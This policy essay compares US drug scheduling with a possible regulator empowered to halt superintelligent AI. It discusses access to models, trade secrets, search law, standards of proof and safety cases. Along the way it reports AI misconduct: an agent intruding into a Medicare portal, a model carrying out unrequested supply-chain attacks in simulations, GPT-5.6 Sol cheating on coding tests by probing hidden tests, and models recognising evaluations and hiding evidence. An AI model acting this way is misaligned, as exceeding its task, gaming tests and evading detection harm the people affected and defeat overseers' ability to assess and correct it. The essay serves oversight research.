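Congress itself put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. In October 2022 President Biden ordered a review, and in August 2023 the health department recommended a move to Schedule III, according to the campaign group Drug Policy Alliance (2026). The government proposed the change in May 2024, but the hearing stalled in January 2025. Mondaq's *Cannabis Rescheduling* (2026) reports that officials abandoned that hearing and called a new one for June 2026, after President Trump ordered them to hurry.

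That hearing took eleven days. In September the judge suspended the case because opponents wanted to add GAO's audit to the record. He later admitted the audit but refused to hear more witnesses because he already had over 2,500 pages of testimony, according to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026). *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November. The judge still has to make his recommendation, the head of the DEA has to act on it, and opponents may then sue. Reconsidering this drug has already taken more than four years, while the DEA can ban a new one in 30 days.

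Much of the dispute concerns the meaning of "currently accepted medical use". The DEA used to apply a five-part test, whose requirements included well-controlled clinical studies. The health department applied a new two-part test, which takes account of medical use under state programmes. The DEA's brief (DEA 2026) relies on an opinion from Justice Department lawyers that the old test was insufficient and the new one is legally sound. The test changed although the statute did not, so whoever chooses the test has considerable control over the result. The same would be true of a law about AI systems that exceed human performance "across most domains".

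The GAO audit reached no conclusion about cannabis, but it found that the DEA had no policies or procedures for how its staff evaluate or schedule substances. Opponents used this finding to argue that an evaluation is "only as good as the process that produced it", according to National Law Review's *Hurry Up and Wait* (2026). The lack of written procedures leaves the DEA open to attack, and the financial regulators lost to MetLife partly because they had departed from their written guidance. An AI regulator should therefore write its procedures before its first case and follow them.

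The hearing was also lopsided. The DEA admitted only outside parties who opposed the change, although the government could speak for it. The agency told at least some supporters that they did not qualify because the proposed rule would not harm them. An AI regulator that proposed a halt under the same rule would admit the developer and its customers but exclude most independent scientists who favoured the halt.

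Critics of Schedule I also complain that it obstructs the research that could justify removing a drug from it. Scientists need special permission to study a Schedule I drug, so they do fewer studies, and officials then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to move the drug. The Justice Department (2026) partly accepted this criticism when it said rescheduling would help researchers. A halted AI model could face the same problem, because its developer could not run the tests needed to show that it was safe. The law would deliberately obstruct work on a real superintelligence, but in case a model had been classified by mistake, it could let a government laboratory keep a copy and test it, at some risk of theft.

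Slow reversal is also much easier to defend for superintelligence than for cannabis. If officials wrongly keep a safe system switched off for four years, the public loses its benefits for that time, but if they release a dangerous one, they may be unable to correct the mistake. This argument does not justify leaving an ordinary commercial model's legal status unresolved for years because it happened to resemble a banned one.

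Officials did find a faster way to loosen the rules on some cannabis. When a treaty requires the United States to control a drug, the act lets the Attorney General skip the usual findings and procedures and choose the schedule he thinks most appropriate. In April 2026 he used this clause to move approved marijuana medicines and state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III (Mondaq, *Relief, Finally?*, 2026). Opponents have challenged the order in court. If Congress adds a treaty shortcut to an AI law, the law should say whether officials may use the shortcut to lift a halt as well as to impose one.

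### An AI version of the schedules

The AI column below is an inference from the drug statute and does not summarise any bill.

| Drug law | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for abuse; history and scope of abuse | Dangerous abilities in tests; incidents and near misses | A new system has no history |
| Pharmacological effect; state of knowledge | Measured abilities; how well testers can predict behaviour | Scores depend on the set-up |
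| Risk to public health | Probability and size of harm from misuse or loss of control | Few past cases to estimate from |
| Dependence | How hard it would be for businesses to manage without the system | Grows after release |
| Immediate precursor | Ability to build a superintelligent system | Ordinary coding models help a little |
| Schedule I | Superintelligence: no training, deployment or use | Needs a workable definition |
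| Schedules II to V | Lesser systems, under lighter conditions as the danger falls | Dangers may not form a single scale |
| Temporary order | Short halt while the regulator investigates | May last for years |
| Analogue rule | Halt extends to similar models | "Similar" is vague |

Dependence matters for AI systems too. If hospitals and banks come to rely on a model, switching it off will itself cause harm, and officials will hesitate to order it. This is a reason to decide whether a model is superintelligent before that reliance develops.

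The precursor rule is perhaps the most useful part to copy. The DEA may list an immediate precursor, roughly the last ingredient before the drug, without making the usual findings. But it may not list other substances solely because they are precursors of that precursor. An AI law might similarly cover a model that could build a superintelligent system by itself. Without a similar limit, the regulator could then ban the model that helped build that one, then the one before it, and eventually most software.

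### How a model differs from a molecule

The schedules work as lists because a molecule, unlike an AI model, is stable. Carpenter and Ezell made this point about drug approval. Many entries also cover a drug's salts and isomers, which chemists can identify. An inspector would learn much less from a model's name, so an AI regulator would have to reopen cases after major changes to a model, and developers would have to report those changes.

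Any laboratory with the right equipment, a sample and permission can test a drug, so outside scientists can check the government's claims. But a single company may hold the only copy of an AI model, and a scientific veto like the health department's would then have little effect unless the scientists could examine the model themselves.

Drug law can apply before a sale because it forbids unauthorised manufacture and possession. An AI law could also forbid training and private use. But the DEA usually learns of a new drug from seizures, overdoses or online sales, and a model that has never left its developer's data centre produces none of these. A regulator would need developers to register large training runs in advance, much as laboratories register with the DEA before they handle controlled drugs.

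Only a few companies can train a frontier model. A regulator that made about 14 final decisions a year, as the DEA does, could therefore probably keep up with new models if it didn't also have to rule on every later modification.

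## Access to unreleased models and company records

How well a regulator can judge a frontier model depends on how much the developer lets it see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only enter questions and read the answers. With grey-box access, the tester can also see some of the model's internal calculations and train it further on their own data. White-box access exposes everything, including the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The agency or panel would also want other evidence, such as the company's records and what its staff know.

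### What each kind of access can show

Published results are the least intrusive source of evidence. They can justify opening a case, but they're a poor basis for deciding one, because the company chose the tests, the set-up and the publication date.

Query access lets the regulator choose the tests. However, a model that refuses a dangerous request looks much like one that cannot carry it out, and *Expanding External Access* warns that safeguards can hide a model's true abilities. Companies may also limit the number of queries. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time, a tester who tries 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 200 tries, the chance falls below 2%.

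Testing a model without its safeguards can reveal behaviour that the safeguards might have blocked. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests, switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the victim gets from somebody else. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. The Next Web reports a figure of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were simulations, though, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that such results may reveal little about behaviour in other settings.

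Internal logs record what a model did during the company's tests and daily work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-release tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI suspended access to the model and wrote new tests. An outsider with a few weeks of query access would probably have missed these failures too.

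Logs are hard to review because of their volume. Three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong or overconfident. METR, the non-profit that employs two of the three, has since warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so a regulator would also need to know that the logs are complete.

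Training records include the data, the amount of computation and the saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. Reviewers can use them to find out whether test questions leaked into the training data, whether training rewarded deception, and how fast an ability was growing when the run ended. The records don't establish what the finished model can do, because nobody can reliably predict that from the data and computation.

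With a copy of the weights, the regulator can run any test without the company watching, or train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. But it needs powerful computers to do so. It also needs the company's harness, the software that surrounds the model, because the same weights can produce very different scores with a different harness.

Staff interviews are the most intrusive form of access because they can reveal things nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees are better at pointing to evidence than at giving estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*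 (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a speedup for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent intruded into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the intrusion and at least ten days after finding out about it.

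A legal duty to report incidents would have shortened only the part of the delay after the company noticed the incident. Shortening the earlier part would have required someone to read the agent's logs sooner. Even an inspector with standing access would have had to search an enormous amount of material without knowing that anything was wrong.

Outsiders still depend on the developer after an incident becomes known. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a regulator called in afterwards as the typical black-box investigator, who can observe a system's outward behaviour but needs its owner's cooperation to see anything more. Australian officials could examine their own portal but could not tell from it what instructions the agent had received or whether other agents had done the same elsewhere.

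### Powers to demand access

Of the American bills, the Hawley–Blumenthal *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) grants the strongest power of access. The Energy Secretary could ask for a system's code, training data, weights, interface and architecture, and detailed information about its training. The list is open-ended, so it could presumably include internal test logs, but the bill does not mention staff interviews.

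The bill would cover a developer as soon as it took steps to begin a training run. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system, but the daily fine would matter more to a company that didn't plan to release its best model. At the minimum of $1 million a day, refusing for a year would cost $365 million. That is about 7% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but a much richer company might decide to pay it.

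Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act already give the European Commission powers to obtain developers' records and access their models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents the act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission's scientific panel can ask it to make such a request. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

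A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission made its first binding requests in August 2026. Neither article mentions model weights or staff interviews, and because the act exempts research, it is doubtful that the Commission could demand a model that a company never intends to market.

California was the first American state to legislate, and New York and Illinois have followed. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures somebody, so the law might not cover a break-in like the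 one at Medicare. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours. Under these reporting duties, the state depends on what the company has noticed and how the company describes it.

The US government relies on developers' consent for access to unreleased models. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes an early example from 2024, when American and British government testers examined an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release under voluntary agreements. President Trump's voluntary arrangement of June 2026 also applies before release, so a developer with no plans to release a model has no reason to take part, even if that model is the most capable in existence.

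### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak the architecture, though it may share parts of it when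 the stakes justify it. Under S. 2938, the government could demand the architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

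An earlier METR project at Anthropic gives some idea of how useful such access is. For 11 weeks, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, one of the abilities a deciding body would most want to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw internal data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, which left out some of the newest unreleased models.

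The change from 1.7 to 1.9 proves little by itself, since METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could claim that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The company's internal data make that claim hard to defend.

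Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a government body that can keep them confidential.

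Inside access can also let outsiders check a company's judgement. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A regulator that read only the company's published case would not have known how uncertain this was.

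OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Only one training run |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers | Restricted contact with staff |
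| Transluce | Review the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publication on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR, none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

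The most damaging restriction for a ruling on superintelligence is the one on internal-only models, because a halt would ideally reach a system before its release. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and its unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require the company to send the same document to the regulator and could also protect employees who speak to evaluators. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration, and suggests this may discourage others from talking.

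### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A closer comparison is the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has posted at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid the plant's staff to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to.

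This is roughly what Altman promised, except that the inspectors are government officials and the company cannot shorten their stay. The pay and loyalties of private evaluators are a separate problem. The arrangement should be affordable for AI, since placing two inspectors at each of five frontier developers would take ten people, though they would need far more help with analysis than a plant inspector does.

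The work itself is less similar. A nuclear inspector can compare a pressure reading or a pipe's thickness with a limit that engineers have already agreed on. Inspectors at an AI company would have to design new experiments on a system that changes every week, and they would have no agreed limit to compare the results with. Inspectors miss things even at nuclear plants. Resident inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate almost through the lid of its reactor, and nobody discovered the damage until 2002.

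### Trade secrets

Developers will object that their code, data and weights are trade secrets, which the government must pay for if it takes them. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. It objected when the law let the agency use the data to assess competitors' applications and disclose some of the data to the public.

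The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, but whether the government owed compensation depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. The law guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so breaking that guarantee could require compensation. After 1978 Monsanto knew the agency might use and disclose its data, and it accepted those terms in return for registration. The Court also held that Monsanto should claim compensation afterwards and could not stop the programme in advance.

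Congress should therefore set the terms before the first company hands anything over. S. 2938 does not do this, since it has no section on confidentiality. Setting terms is easier under licensing than under designation because the developer gets something in return. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to apply the Monsanto reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, is not a special benefit that the government grants. A developer would argue that selling an AI model is more like selling raisins. The government would have the stronger argument for a system that may be superintelligent, but perhaps not for every model above a compute threshold.

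A company loses much less when a regulator examines its secrets and keeps them confidential than when the regulator publishes them or passes them to rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes two ways to reduce leaks. Clean rooms are isolated environments for examining sensitive material, and clean teams are groups whose members take no part in competitive decisions. Anthropic already uses a similar safeguard, under which METR staff who work with the company on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

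### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment limits how officials may inspect a business. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck this down by five votes to four. It ruled that a hotelier must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. The Court recognises an exception for closely regulated industries, but listed only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard.

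AI development is not on that list, and the majority was clearly reluctant to lengthen it. S. 2938 is vulnerable here because it sets out no procedure for a developer to contest a request before the fine begins. A company that spent 30 days in court and lost might owe $30 million. Congress could suspend the fine until a judge has ruled and require the company to preserve the model and its logs in the meantime. The Court suggested something similar for hotels, where an officer who fears that somebody will alter the register can guard it until the hearing. Congress would also need to decide whether a training run may continue while the judge considers the request.

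### Theft of the regulator's copy

A regulator that collects model weights becomes a target for spies and criminals. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Evaluators have also been targeted. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which intruders stole a key to public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

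In most cases the regulator can avoid holding a copy by testing the model in a clean room at the developer's data centre. However, the company might watch the tests and train its next model to pass them, or present a weaker model for inspection. Officials could bring their own test questions on their own machines. They could also compare a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, with the fingerprint of the model that the company's staff use. The regulator would then take a copy only as a last resort, when it has reason to think a developer is cheating.

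## Evidence, burden of proof and standard of proof

Even with full access to a model, a deciding body will rarely be certain whether the model is superintelligent. The model's test scores may conflict, and the body must still either halt the model or let it continue. How sure the body should be before ordering a halt depends on whether wrongly halting the model would do more harm than wrongly letting it continue.

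### When to halt under uncertainty

The body can halt a system that isn't superintelligent, at a cost C, or it can miss one that is, at a cost M. Let p be the probability that the system is superintelligent. A halt is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Letting the system continue has an expected cost of p × M. The body should therefore order a halt when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

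p > C / (C + M)

If missing a superintelligent system does as much harm as a wrongful halt, the standard of proof is a 50% probability that the system is superintelligent. If it does nine times as much harm, the standard falls to 10%.

To estimate p, the body must combine its test results with what it believed beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts with a 5% probability that a system is superintelligent, and that its test flags 80% of superintelligent systems and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 would be superintelligent, and the test would flag 40 of them, along with 95 of the other 950. So 40 of the 135 flagged systems would be superintelligent, or about 30%. Of the 865 systems the test did not flag, 10 would be superintelligent, or about 1.2%.

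A body that must find superintelligence "more likely than not" could not order a halt even after the positive result. But if M is 99 times C, the bar is 1%, so the body would order a halt before the test, at 5%, and keep it in place even after the negative result. The test would therefore make no difference. A second negative result would lower the probability to about 0.3% if the two tests were independent, but they might not be, because a model that hides an ability in one test could well hide it in the next.

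The starting figure matters too. After the same positive result, a panel member who started at 1% would arrive at 7.5%, and one who started at 20% would arrive at 67%, so the ruling might depend on how the panel votes. The 80% detection rate is even harder to defend. Doctors can measure how often a test catches a disease by trying it on patients who have the disease, but nobody has a confirmed superintelligence to test. The body would have to guess the rate from the test's performance on weaker systems.

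### The costs of the two mistakes

Economists can estimate some of the harm from a wrongful halt, such as the developer's lost revenue and delays to products that depend on the model. Estimating the harm from failing to identify a superintelligent system requires forecasting what the system would do and judging how much that would matter.

Suppose a wrongful halt costs $1 trillion, and the deciding body values each of the eight billion people now alive at $1 million. If one in ten superintelligent systems would kill everybody, a missed case has an expected cost of $800 trillion, and the bar for a halt is about a 0.12% probability that the system is superintelligent. If only one in 10,000 would do so, the expected cost is $0.8 trillion and the bar is 56%. No experiment could settle which forecast is right. If the body also counted people not yet born, the expected cost of a missed case could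 become many times larger without any new evidence about the system.

An AI enthusiast would count the benefits of a superintelligent system that stayed under control against the harm of a missed case, and might conclude that a missed case is a gain on balance. A legislature that bans superintelligence has rejected that view, but the ban doesn't settle how much worse a missed case is than a wrongful halt. Supporters of a ban can't avoid that question by calling the loss from a missed case infinite, because the standard of proof would then be zero and the body would have to halt every program with any chance of being superintelligent.

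Choosing C and M therefore means deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and on whose behalf. Computer scientists have no special authority to decide that. If the law doesn't specify a ratio or a standard of proof, each member of the deciding body will apply their own, probably without disclosing it.

A 45-day delay harms a developer much less than a permanent ban, but an AI system that escaped during those 45 days could do as much harm as one that escaped later. The law can therefore reasonably demand less proof for a short halt. The FRONTIER Act does this to some extent, since it requires a written finding only for its longer orders.

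### What the legal standards would permit

Courts seldom express standards of proof as percentages, but "preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in civil lawsuits, means more likely than not, a probability above 50%. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this standard also applies in formal agency hearings unless Congress has chosen another.

"Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard, which lawyers often put at around 75%. The Supreme Court required it in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) before a state could confine someone to a mental hospital indefinitely, because the person had far more to lose from a mistake than the state did. Under the formula, a 75% threshold makes sense only if a wrongful halt is three times as bad as a missed case. Few supporters of a ban believe that, but the standard sounds like ordinary fairness, and developers will probably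 ask for it.

"Substantial evidence" is a weaker standard than its name suggests. A court reviewing a finding under this standard asks whether a reasonable person could accept the conclusion on the evidence, even if the judge would not. The same record can contain substantial evidence for opposite conclusions. A law that sets only this standard therefore doesn't specify how probable superintelligence must be before the agency acts.

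Precaution is the usual argument for acting on weaker evidence. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The declaration doesn't set a minimum probability, but courts have demanded some evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not proved that it endangered people, but said conjecture alone would not have been enough. By that reasoning, a European regulator would need evidence about the particular system as well as a general argument that superintelligence is dangerous.

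American judges have sometimes used reasoning similar to the formula. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a federal appeals court told judges to grant a temporary injunction if the plaintiff's chance of winning times the harm of refusing the injunction exceeds the defendant's chance of winning times the harm of granting it. Florida's attorney general made a similar argument in September 2026, when he asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes his claim that the equities "could not be more one-sided", since OpenAI concedes that the technology might threaten human survival. But a large possible harm is not enough for an injunction in the federal courts. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely.

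Congress can avoid this difficulty by changing what the agency has to prove. In the Benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court's leading opinion required a workplace safety agency to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk. However, the risk could be small, and the opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might be significant. If a law let an agency halt any system with at least a 1% chance of being superintelligent, the agency could meet the ordinary standard by showing that the chance was probably at least 1%. Judges would apply a familiar rule, and the agency could still act early.

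### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The table shows how different rules apply to the illustrative system, treating "clear and convincing" as a 75% probability.

| What the law requires | Halt when p exceeds | Before the test (5%) | Positive result (30%) | Negative result (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator proves superintelligence, clear and convincing evidence | 75% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
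| Regulator proves superintelligence, more likely than not | 50% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Developer disproves it, more likely than not | 50% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Developer disproves it, clear and convincing evidence | 25% | Continue | Halt | Continue |
| Developer disproves it to 99% certainty | 1% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

Moving the burden of proof to the developer doesn't change the outcome here if the standard remains "more likely than not". After the positive result, there is still a 70% chance that the system isn't superintelligent, so the developer meets that standard. A legislator who wants the shift to protect the public also has to raise the standard the developer must meet.

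The burden of proof matters more when there is little evidence. A court normally doesn't start from a 5% estimate; it expects the side with the burden to produce evidence. If the regulator has the burden, a developer gains by losing its logs or supplying a poor harness. If the developer has it, the same behaviour leads to a halt. But no developer can show that a model lacks an ability under every possible set-up, and New Zealand's drug law shows what happens when applicants can't produce the evidence the law requires. A compromise is to make the regulator show grounds for suspicion, such as a very large training run or a serious incident, and then make the developer pass tests that the regulator specified in advance.

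OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed putting much of this burden on developers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

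Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a legal limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't include the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

### Safety cases

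A developer that bears the burden of proof can try to meet it with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not cause a catastrophe", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for weak evidence and for dangers that none of the claims covers.

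The claims that Apollo Research is examining at OpenAI show what such an argument might contain. thezvi lists four: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, strong tests do not bring out subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An argument that depends on several claims can fall well short of a strict standard even when each claim is likely to be true. If a safety case needed all four of these claims, and each were 95% likely and independent of the others, the argument would be about 81% likely to hold. To reach 99%, each claim would have to be about 99.75% likely.

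*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied safety cases to the development of AI systems as well as their release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

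OpenAI's guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment inside or outside the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do and set limits on how often a model may recognise a test before the company blocks the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

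thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but would not add up to an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That last change would be especially useful to a regulator, because with superintelligence a failed attempt may be the only warning.

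A flat ban forbids superintelligent systems whether or not they are safe, so a safety case, which argues that a system is safe, would not settle every question under such a ban. A developer that argued its system was extremely capable but well contained would be helping to prove the regulator's case. It would instead need to argue that the system lacked the banned abilities, using mostly test results as evidence.

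### Three scores for one model

A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that test results depend on how the tester counts them. METR (2026) wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

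The model often cheated. In one task, it put code into trial submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
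|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The interval for the middle figure runs from under two working days to over five working years, because discarding the attempts removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks.

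Suppose a law halted any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well under the limit by METR's usual method and over it by the other two. Even with the usual method, the decision would depend on the standard of proof. That method's interval, taken at face value, implies about a 2.5% chance that the true figure is above 40 hours. A body that required a preponderance of the evidence would not halt the model, but one that acted on any chance above 1% would.

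Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable if the tester wants to know whether the model can do the job as instructed. It may be wrong for a ruling on superintelligence, because finding a loophole in the test is a sign of a dangerous ability. But counting the attempt as a success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided. A deciding body could score the coding and the rule-breaking separately, using a method it chose before seeing the results. It would also have to repeat the longest tasks in an environment without the loopholes to find out how the model performs on them.

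METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion was probably right, but a regulator would find it awkward to defend a ruling that relied on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

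### Models that recognise a test

METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation it was in. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and a capable one could hide abilities that would get it halted. Suppose this reduced the share of superintelligent systems that the illustrative test catches from 80% to 40%. After a negative result, the probability that a system is superintelligent would then be 3.4% instead of 1.2%. If every superintelligent system hid its abilities perfectly, the test would flag only systems that are not superintelligent, so a negative result would raise the probability slightly, from 5% to 5.5%.

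Good behaviour is therefore ambiguous evidence. METR took some comfort from the fairly open way OpenAI's model misbehaved, and from OpenAI having caught and reported it. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. However, a regulator can't treat both good and bad results as proof of danger, or no developer could pass. It could instead look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

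### Companies that rule on themselves

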